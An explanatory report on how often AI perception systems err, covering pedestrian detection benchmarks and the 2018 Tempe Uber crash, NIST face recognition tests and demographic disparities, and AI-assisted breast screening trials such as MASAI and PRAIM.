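None of the studies described here gives a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis or the Chinese fleets. Estimating one would require the number of miles driven with nobody at the wheel, a full list of crashes and a human benchmark from the same streets. NHTSA's reports could supply the list of crashes for Tesla's American service, but they don't cover robotaxis in China. Miles driven with a human supervisor would be a poor substitute for driverless miles, because the supervisor may prevent crashes that the rate is supposed to count.

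## Object detection for driving: errors per image and errors per mile

Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. The neural networks that find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images fail far more often. On public benchmarks, even good ones miss several in a hundred clearly visible pedestrians and up to a third of those largely hidden. A company's own networks may well be better than these research networks, but much of the gap comes from how researchers count misses and how the rest of the car handles them.

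### How researchers score a detector

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. People draw boxes around the real objects, and a program matches these boxes to the detector's. Fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A pedestrian normally counts as found if the IoU is above 0.5.

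Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 pixels of width and together cover 50, so the IoU is 0.6 and they match. If the error is 15 pixels, the IoU is 25/55, or 0.45, and they don't match. The benchmark then records both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector detected the person.

The miss rate is the number of missed objects divided by the number of labelled ones. It depends on the confidence threshold, so pedestrian benchmarks average it over nine thresholds, chosen to give between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image:

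log-average miss rate = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

Average precision, the other common score, also covers many thresholds. At each threshold, precision is the share of detections that are correct and recall is the share of real objects found (one minus the miss rate). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over object classes.

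### Results for pedestrians

CityPersons is a standard benchmark of daytime street scenes from 27 cities. Its main "reasonable" subset contains pedestrians who are at least 65% visible and at least 50 pixels tall. *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025) reports a log-average miss rate of 7.7% on this subset, or 1.1 nines per pedestrian. That was the best result in the paper's comparison, but *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) had already reported 6.7% with a model trained first on two other datasets. The table adds results for Caltech, an older benchmark filmed in Los Angeles, and for the daytime leader in Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, which no longer accepts entries.

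| Benchmark and detector | Reasonable | Small | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, Huang and colleagues | 7.7% | 9.9% | 32.0% |
| CityPersons, Khan and colleagues, extra training data | 6.7% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Caltech, Huang and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Caltech, Khan and colleagues, extra training data | 1.0% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| EuroCity Persons by day, final leader | 4.2% | 9.5% | 21.6% |

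Caltech also has a human benchmark. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) asked experts to mark the pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order to keep them from using motion as a clue. The best detectors of the time made about ten times as many errors as the experts. By 2023, Khan and colleagues had reported 0.87% for their detector and 0.88% for people, or about two nines each.

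This parity depends heavily on the training data. The same detector missed 3.1% when trained only on Caltech images and 13.1% when trained only on EuroCity images. The human score may also slightly overstate the experts' accuracy, because the corrected answer key reuses some of their own boxes.

Detectors miss distant pedestrians more often than near ones, and most pedestrians in these benchmarks are far away. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop. In their CityPersons test, 348 of the clearly visible pedestrians were within that distance and 1,269 were farther away. They trained 44 detectors of four types. The log-average miss rate, averaged within each type, was between 3.8% and 5.2% for the near group and between 9.0% and 12.4% for the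 far one.

They then chose the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. Of the 44 detectors, 37 missed none of the 348 and the other seven missed one each. That is a much better result, but by the rule of three, no misses in 348 trials only shows a miss rate below about 0.9%, or roughly two nines of reliability. The low thresholds also produced many "ghosts", detections unrelated to any real pedestrian. Even the detector with the fewest ghosts reported about one for every two images.

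Hidden pedestrians are even harder to detect. On the KITTI driving benchmark, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found higher miss rates for people seen from the side and for people standing with their legs together, as they might while waiting to cross.

Caltech and CityPersons contain only daytime scenes, so scores on them don't show how well detectors work in the dark. Khan and colleagues' detector had a miss rate of 18.7% on TJU, a Chinese dataset that includes night scenes, compared with 8.5% on CityPersons without extra training data. Darkness may explain part of the difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

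### Results with several sensors

Driverless cars usually combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The nuScenes benchmark tests such combinations on 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre on the ground, regardless of how much their boxes overlap. The benchmark calculates average precision for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averages the results over the limits and ten object classes to get mean average precision (mAP). A second score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

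*MambaFusion* (2025) reports an mAP of 73.0% and an NDS of 75.2% on the test set for IS-Fusion, a camera and lidar system from 2024. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists MV2DFusion, CLS-3D and ECL3D as the highest scorers among the methods it covers. Systems without lidar do much worse. In *RLG-TPV* (2026), the camera and radar system CRT-Fusion has an mAP of 50.0% on the validation set, compared with 72.8% for IS-Fusion, though CRT-Fusion used smaller images.

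mAP falls when the system misses objects, raises false alarms, or places a car 60 centimetres from its true position, which exceeds the strictest limit. An mAP of 73% therefore does not mean that the system misses 27% of objects, and it cannot be converted directly into nines. The benchmark also leaves out every object that returned no lidar or radar signal, which makes it easier, because some of those objects are presumably the hardest to detect.

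### From misses per image to crashes per mile

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap between detection errors and crashes. The nuScenes validation set has about 20 labelled objects per frame. At 25 miles per hour, a car takes 144 seconds to cover a mile, so at an assumed ten frames per second it processes 1,440 frames and has about 29,000 chances to miss an object. A detector with a 5% miss rate would miss about 1,500 times per mile. At Waymo's injury crash rate, it would miss around two billion times for every injury crash.

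Most of these misses are harmless because the object doesn't affect what the car should do. The miss rate counts a pedestrian on a distant pavement the same as one directly in front of the car. Small position errors often don't matter either. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) fed deliberately faulty detections to Apollo, an open-source driving program, in a simulator. Changing how far a jaywalking pedestrian was misplaced made little difference to safety.

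Many other misses last only a frame or two. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when it has barely moved. A tracker, a program that links detections over time, can fill the gap by estimating where the object should be now. In another of their simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues randomly hid the car ahead from Apollo while Apollo was following it. Detecting the car more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more than the detection rate.

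Even short gaps in detection can be dangerous. In simulations from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway led to a collision in 27.3% of runs. These collisions happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

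A second type of sensor can fill some gaps that a tracker can't, and it is also necessary for checking the detector. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that software can test whether a reported object has a plausible speed but needs another source of data to notice an object the detector never reported. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that poor conditions affect cameras and lidar differently, so one may still work when the other doesn't.

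Cautious driving gives the detector more time and an easier task. By the formula that Feifel and colleagues use, a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 22 metres from 30 km/h. The slower car can therefore detect a pedestrian later, when they are nearer and larger in the image, and still stop in time.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and a crash becomes likely only after ten consecutive misses, or one second at ten frames per second. If each frame were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in ten given frames would be:

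0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 13 nines

At 36,000 frames an hour, a run of ten misses would begin about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour that a pedestrian is in view. That is close to the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, even though the detector has only 1.3 nines of reliability per frame.

But consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. A pedestrian who is hard to detect now, perhaps because a parked van hides their legs, will probably be just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Suppose that one pedestrian in 100 is so hard that the detector misses them in 95% of frames, and that it misses the other 99 in about 4.1%. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of ten misses in a row for a randomly chosen pedestrian is now:

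0.01 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.99 × 0.041¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 2.2 nines

This is about 60 billion times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the one hard pedestrian. So the average miss rate per frame is almost useless for predicting long gaps unless we know how the misses cluster.

Safety engineers have to account for sequences of errors when they argue that a detector is good enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that connects errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors and varies with conditions such as rain, which can disturb many frames in a row.

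### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency.)

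| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
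| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never made full use of several seconds of data on a person walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. She was away from a crosswalk in every frame, so more frames did not make a correct classification more likely.

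The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software planned only to slow the car gradually, because it was designed not to brake hard when hard braking could no longer prevent a collision.

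Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The human operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

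Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced the tracking failure in their simulator. They gave Apollo perfect detection of a jaywalking pedestrian, with a miss rate of zero, but made the tracker lose her at random and treat her as a new object. As the chance of losing her approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed and didn't brake.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

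## Face recognition in US government tests since 2010

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main tests of commercial face recognition programs. It keeps most of its test photographs private, so companies can't tune their programs to them, as developers can with the public pedestrian benchmarks. Companies send NIST finished programs, and it runs them without alteration. NIST has tested searches of photo collections since 2002, so its results give an unusually long record of error rates.

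### Two tasks and four error rates

Verification compares one face with another, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport photograph. Identification compares one face with a gallery that may contain millions of people. In both tasks, a neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program compares two lists to produce a similarity score. A score at or above a set threshold counts as a match.

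NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates for each task:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anybody at or above the threshold.
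- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold.

The first two have a comparison as their denominator and the last two have a search, which may involve millions of comparisons.

Police investigators often search without a threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a person reviews them. The usual measure for these searches is the rank-one miss rate, the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the right person does not come first. Automatic systems need a high threshold because nobody has time to review every search.

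Miss rates depend heavily on whether a match must also score above a threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested a Microsoft algorithm on a gallery of 12 million people. Its rank-one miss rate, the share of searches in which the right person did not come first, was 0.45%, or 2.3 nines. When the threshold was set so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery raised a false alarm, it missed 15.8%, or 0.8 nines. In many of the additional misses, the right person still came first but scored below the threshold.

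### From one comparison to a gallery of millions

If a program compares a face with each of N people in a gallery, and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, then:

expected false candidates = N × false match rate

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID. That is six nines per comparison, which seems ample for a phone with one owner. In a gallery of 12 million, the same rate would produce an average of 12 false candidates per search, and a search with none would be extremely rare.

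To limit false alarms to one search in 1,000, the program would need a false match rate of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The best algorithms come close to this. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) works through a case with 331,254 searches for absent people in a gallery of 26.1 million photographs, or about 8.6 trillion comparisons. At a threshold that let through 828 false positives, the rates were:

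828 ÷ 331,254 searches = 0.0025, or 2.6 nines per search

828 ÷ 8.6 trillion comparisons ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or 10 nines per comparison

The formula fails for some programs because they adjust their scores to the gallery or use an index to avoid comparing the searched face with every face in it. Some of these programs keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows.

Even three nines per search, or one false alarm per 1,000 searches, can be too few if almost nobody who passes the camera is on the watchlist. NIST gives the example of a football stadium that checks tens of thousands of visitors a day. With 50,000 visitors, staff would get about 50 false alarms. If five people on the list attended, at least nine alarms in ten would be wrong. US regulators found that face recognition in the stores of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had generated thousands of false matches, and banned the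 company from using it for five years.

### How far the miss rates have fallen

The cleanest measure of progress is a test that Grother and colleagues repeated exactly, with the same photographs and a gallery of 1.6 million people. The table also includes the newer test with 12 million people, each represented by their most recent police photograph. Each figure is the lowest that NIST listed, so the two miss rates in the same row may come from different algorithms.

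| Gallery | Algorithms from | Rank-one miss rate | Nines | Miss rate at one false alarm per 1,000 searches | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million people | October 2013 | 4.1% | 1.4 | 9.7% | 1.0 |
| 1.6 million people | June 2018 | 0.23% | 2.6 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 12 million people | June 2018 | 0.45% | 2.3 | 10.7% | 1.0 |
| 12 million people | October 2018 | 0.31% | 2.5 | 5.8% | 1.2 |

The two galleries contain different photographs, so only rows with the same gallery are directly comparable.

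Between 2010 and 2013, the leading developer, NEC, cut its misses by about 30%, or 0.15 nines. Its rank-one miss rate was 4.1% in 2013, so it was probably about 6% in 2010. Over the next five years, the best rate improved by 1.25 nines. Grother and colleagues attribute this to deep convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and build up more complex features layer by layer. Developers replaced their older methods with these networks between the 2013 and 2018 tests, and at least 28 developers overtook the best algorithm of 2013.

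NIST's summaries give lower figures than the table because they refer to galleries with several photographs of each person. The 2018 report's "below 0.2%" is a rank-one miss rate of 0.19% on such a gallery. The 2019 report's rate "approaching 0.1%" is 0.12%, after NIST removed test images that didn't belong, such as side views and photographs filed under the wrong person. When the gallery held only the most recent photograph of each person, the same correction reduced NEC's miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of its apparent misses came from faults in the test.

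NIST wrote in 2019 that error rates had fallen by two orders of magnitude since 2010. That seems a little high for rank-one searches, where the rate fell from about 6% to 0.13%, a factor of 45.

Later results are harder to compare with these because NIST (2021) permanently removed some of the unsuitable images, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. In February 2023 the best algorithm in the 12-million test had a miss rate of 0.12%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. If that is a rank-one rate, it is barely lower than NEC's corrected 0.13%.

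Automatic searches had more room to improve. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at a fixed false positive rate. NEC's best algorithm of 2018 missed 5.8% at one false alarm per 1,000 searches, and 0.4% at one per 100 in another test. Depending on which 2018 test is the fairer comparison, NEC's miss rate fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 40.

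The trade press has quoted an implausibly low miss rate of "below 0.001 percent", which would be better than five nines. This probably confuses a percentage with a fraction, since NIST often writes its rates as fractions, and 0.001 is 0.1%, or three nines. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report was 0.038% (58 misses in 154,549 searches), counting a search as successful if the right person appeared anywhere in the top 50 results. A rate of 0.001% would mean one or two misses in that test.

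NIST's tests continue, and vendors still report gains. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its errors in matching visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% in a year, or about 0.2 nines. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk to safety engineers, Grother (2026) said that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new one is unaltered and reasonably clear. By the rule of three, even 154,549 searches without a miss would show only about 4.7 nines.

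### What raises the error rates

Ageing causes many of the remaining misses. NIST enrolled an early photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. A Microsoft algorithm had a rank-one miss rate of 0.3% for photographs up to two years apart and 1.6% for those 14 to 18 years apart. At one false alarm per 1,000 searches, its miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9% between the same two age gaps, while NEC's rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. NEC's algorithm therefore missed about as often after 14 to 18 years as Microsoft's did within two.

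Teenagers' faces change faster than adults'. Grother reports a test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, on a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. The algorithm failed to recognise 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were enrolled in their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better.

Poor photographs also raise the miss rate, particularly when the system has to limit false alarms. The table gives results from the 2019 report for one Microsoft algorithm.

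| Photographs | Rank-one miss rate | Miss rate at one false alarm per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Police portraits | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Webcam pictures | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| News and amateur photographs | 3.3% | 34.4% |

Very small images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a face measuring 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score with a different person's face.

Side views were once nearly useless for searching a gallery of front-facing portraits. By late 2018, a few algorithms could match them almost as accurately as the best programs of 2010 matched front views with each other. Grother has since tested ten algorithms on pictures of himself mixed in with those of 12 million other people, and they found him even from a full side view. But he tested only his own face, and most or all of the algorithms still failed on other pictures of him. NIST also found bruised and bandaged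 faces among the remaining misses in its 2019 results.

Twins cause false matches even in perfect photographs. For a set of twin pairs, NIST added one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 people and then searched for the other. Identical twins very often scored above a threshold meant to allow one false alarm per 1,000 searches. Many fraternal twins did too, though programs usually told a brother from his twin sister. Twins and other multiple births made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, so any national gallery will contain many of them.

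Gallery size has little effect on rank-one misses. NEC's best algorithm missed 0.26% of the time in a gallery of 640,000 people and 0.31% in one of 12 million. The right person usually scores higher than even the closest lookalike, so adding millions of strangers rarely pushes that person out of first place. A larger gallery does create more chances for a false alarm when the person isn't in it.

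### Differences between groups of people

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, or one to more than two orders of magnitude. False negative rates varied less between groups, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm.

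The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on photography. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin, or capture a very tall or very short person's face at an angle if nobody adjusts the camera. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that the developer trained the network on too few faces from some groups.

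In searches of 1.6 million American police photographs, NIST found more false positives for African American women. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, emphasises that NIST called the differences in some highly accurate search algorithms "undetectable". This is a fair point about the best products, but it gives little reassurance to people whose local police or shops use others.

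False alarm rates still differed between demographic groups in December 2025. NIST's slides from that month describe searches for people who were not in a gallery of about 350,000, with the threshold set so that 0.2% of searches for East European women raised a false alarm. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

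Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so each search had more chances to go wrong. Dividing by 3.4 leaves a ratio of about 60 per comparison. NIST makes a similar adjustment for West African women and gets ratios of about 60 for one algorithm and 4 for another.

Verification, which compares two photos directly instead of searching a gallery, shows similar differences. In one example from Grother's talk, photos of two different East European men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons. For West African men of the same ages, the rate was about once in 1,550, roughly 15 times as high.

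NIST says some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, and it now publishes the ratios for each algorithm. It advises users to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This protects that group from false alarms, but the higher threshold also causes more misses for everyone.

### Wrongful arrests and the human part in them

Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches retrieved their photographs. Neither was the man in the picture police were trying to identify. Grother uses both cases to explain why the accuracy of an algorithm differs from the accuracy of an investigation.

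The very low rank-one miss rates apply only when the right person is in the gallery. If he isn't, a program that always returns eight faces will return eight wrong ones, so its false positive identification rate is 100% by design, and a reviewer has to reject all eight. An arrest like these requires human errors by both the reviewer, who accepts a wrong candidate, and the investigators, who act without enough other evidence.

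People are not good at reviewing candidate lists. In research Grother cites, reviewers given lists of eight candidates picked the wrong person in some cases and overlooked the right one in others. He says algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. People may still do better with familiar faces, with twins, and in ruling someone out because of a small feature such as a mole.

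The software also makes the reviewer's task harder, because it searches millions of faces for those that look most like the suspect. An innocent person found this way may resemble the suspect far more than someone police found by other means. The reviewer is therefore a weaker check than their accuracy on random pairs of faces would suggest.

A threshold helps only if the operator keeps to it. In Grother's example of a search with Clearview AI's software, nothing reaches the first threshold, so the operator lowers it and gets two leads. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, the empty first result was correct and both leads are innocent people.

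Critics also object that NIST's photographs are much better than those in real investigations. NIST agrees that its collections don't cover every kind of poor image and that poor images cause more misses, but replies that large differences in false positives appear even with good images. The tests and the two arrests aren't enough to calculate a rate of wrongful arrest per search, which would require knowing how many searches police run, how often the suspect is missing from the gallery, and how often reviewers and investigators accept the wrong person.

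## Missed cancers and false alarms in AI-assisted breast screening and radiology

Breast screening keeps much better records of its errors than police face searches do, because hospitals and cancer registries record who later turns out to have cancer. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms, usually every one to three years. In most of Europe, two radiologists read each set of X-rays (a mammogram) and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. The recall rate is the share of women called back. (In object detection, "recall" is instead another name for sensitivity.)

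*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes three ways to use neural networks in screening. They can point out suspicious areas to a radiologist, sort mammograms by risk so that people read fewer of them, or replace one of the two readers. Most of the good evidence is about the first two uses, in which a radiologist still makes most or all of the decisions.

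### Interval cancers as a count of misses

False alarms are found quickly because further tests show that the woman is healthy. Misses take much longer to find because nobody does a biopsy on a woman whose mammogram looks normal. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are often aggressive. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, calls their rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

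Some interval cancers were not visible at screening because they grew quickly afterwards or didn't show up on an X-ray. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found nothing abnormal in 82 cases and classed the other 37 (31%) as potentially missed. This share may be too high, since a faint shadow is easier to notice when you know that a cancer followed. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, used a middle category of "minimal signs" for such cases.

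Interval cancer counts also leave out tumours that a radiologist overlooks and that cause no symptoms before the next screening finds them.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial led by Lång at four sites in southwest Sweden. It compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists in 105,915 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022.

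In the procedure that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, a commercial neural network called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were instructed to examine the images before turning on the marks that highlighted suspicious areas. Transpara also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a human made every final decision.

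The table combines these results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
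| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers, had seven more false positives and did 44% fewer readings. The improvement in sensitivity came from invasive cancers. For in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, sensitivity was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

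### What "non-inferior" means here

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than the usual method. Before the trial, the researchers set a "non-inferiority margin" of 20%, so they needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with the usual method, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI-supported method passed.

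This result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% fall non-significant, although some press reports presented it as an established benefit. The 20% non-inferiority margin was fairly wide, since a rise of that size would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

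The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it probably overstates how many misses AI prevented, because sensitivity counts only known cancers. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably consists of cancers in the other group that went undetected throughout the follow-up. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. As a result, its share of known cancers missed was about a quarter lower, while its interval cancers per woman were only 12% lower.

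The next screening round should find many of the cancers still undetected in the second group. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on this, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

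Outside experts mostly welcomed the MASAI trial but doubted how widely its results apply. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis noted that it covered only one round of screening. Amy Patel pointed out that American mammograms usually have one reader, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. (Fourteen of the trial's sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience.) In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, said that the trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country.

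A much larger trial, England's EDITH, may resolve some of these doubts. It began recruiting recently and will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). It will run for three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

### MASAI's results in nines

The 82 interval cancers in the AI group give two figures:

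82 ÷ 420 known cancers = 0.195, or 0.7 nines per cancer

82 ÷ 53,043 women = 0.00155, or 2.8 nines per woman screened

Breast cancer is so rare that clearing every woman without examining her would achieve 2.1 nines per woman. AI-assisted screening raises this to 2.8, and the 0.7 it adds equals its nines per cancer. Two radiologists without AI achieved 0.6 nines per cancer and also about 2.8 per woman.

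Germany's screening programme, like Sweden's, used two readers and found a low share of cancers, about 70% to 72% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. For comparison, SIL 1, the least strict industrial safety level, allows at most one failure per ten demands. If each woman with cancer counts as a demand, AI-supported screening failed about twice in ten.

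Part of this shortfall comes from cancers that were not visible on the mammogram. If the Swiss figure of 31% also held in Sweden, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible at screening, and about 29 of the 93 in the group without AI. The miss rate for visible cancers would then be about 7% with AI and 10% without, or 1.2 and 1.0 nines. These estimates are rough and ignore missed cancers that are found at the next screening.

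False alarms are easier to measure than missed cancers. A specificity of 98.5% is 1.8 nines per healthy woman per examination. A Swedish woman who is screened every two years from age 40 to 74 has 18 examinations. If false alarms were independent, her chance of at least one would be about 24% (1 − 0.985¹⁸).

### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI and closer to ordinary practice, but the researchers did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use software from the company Vara. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

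The software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It showed no assessment of the rest.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves about 31 false alarms per 1,000 women with AI, twice the Swedish rate. So the two programmes set quite different thresholds for recall, with or without AI.

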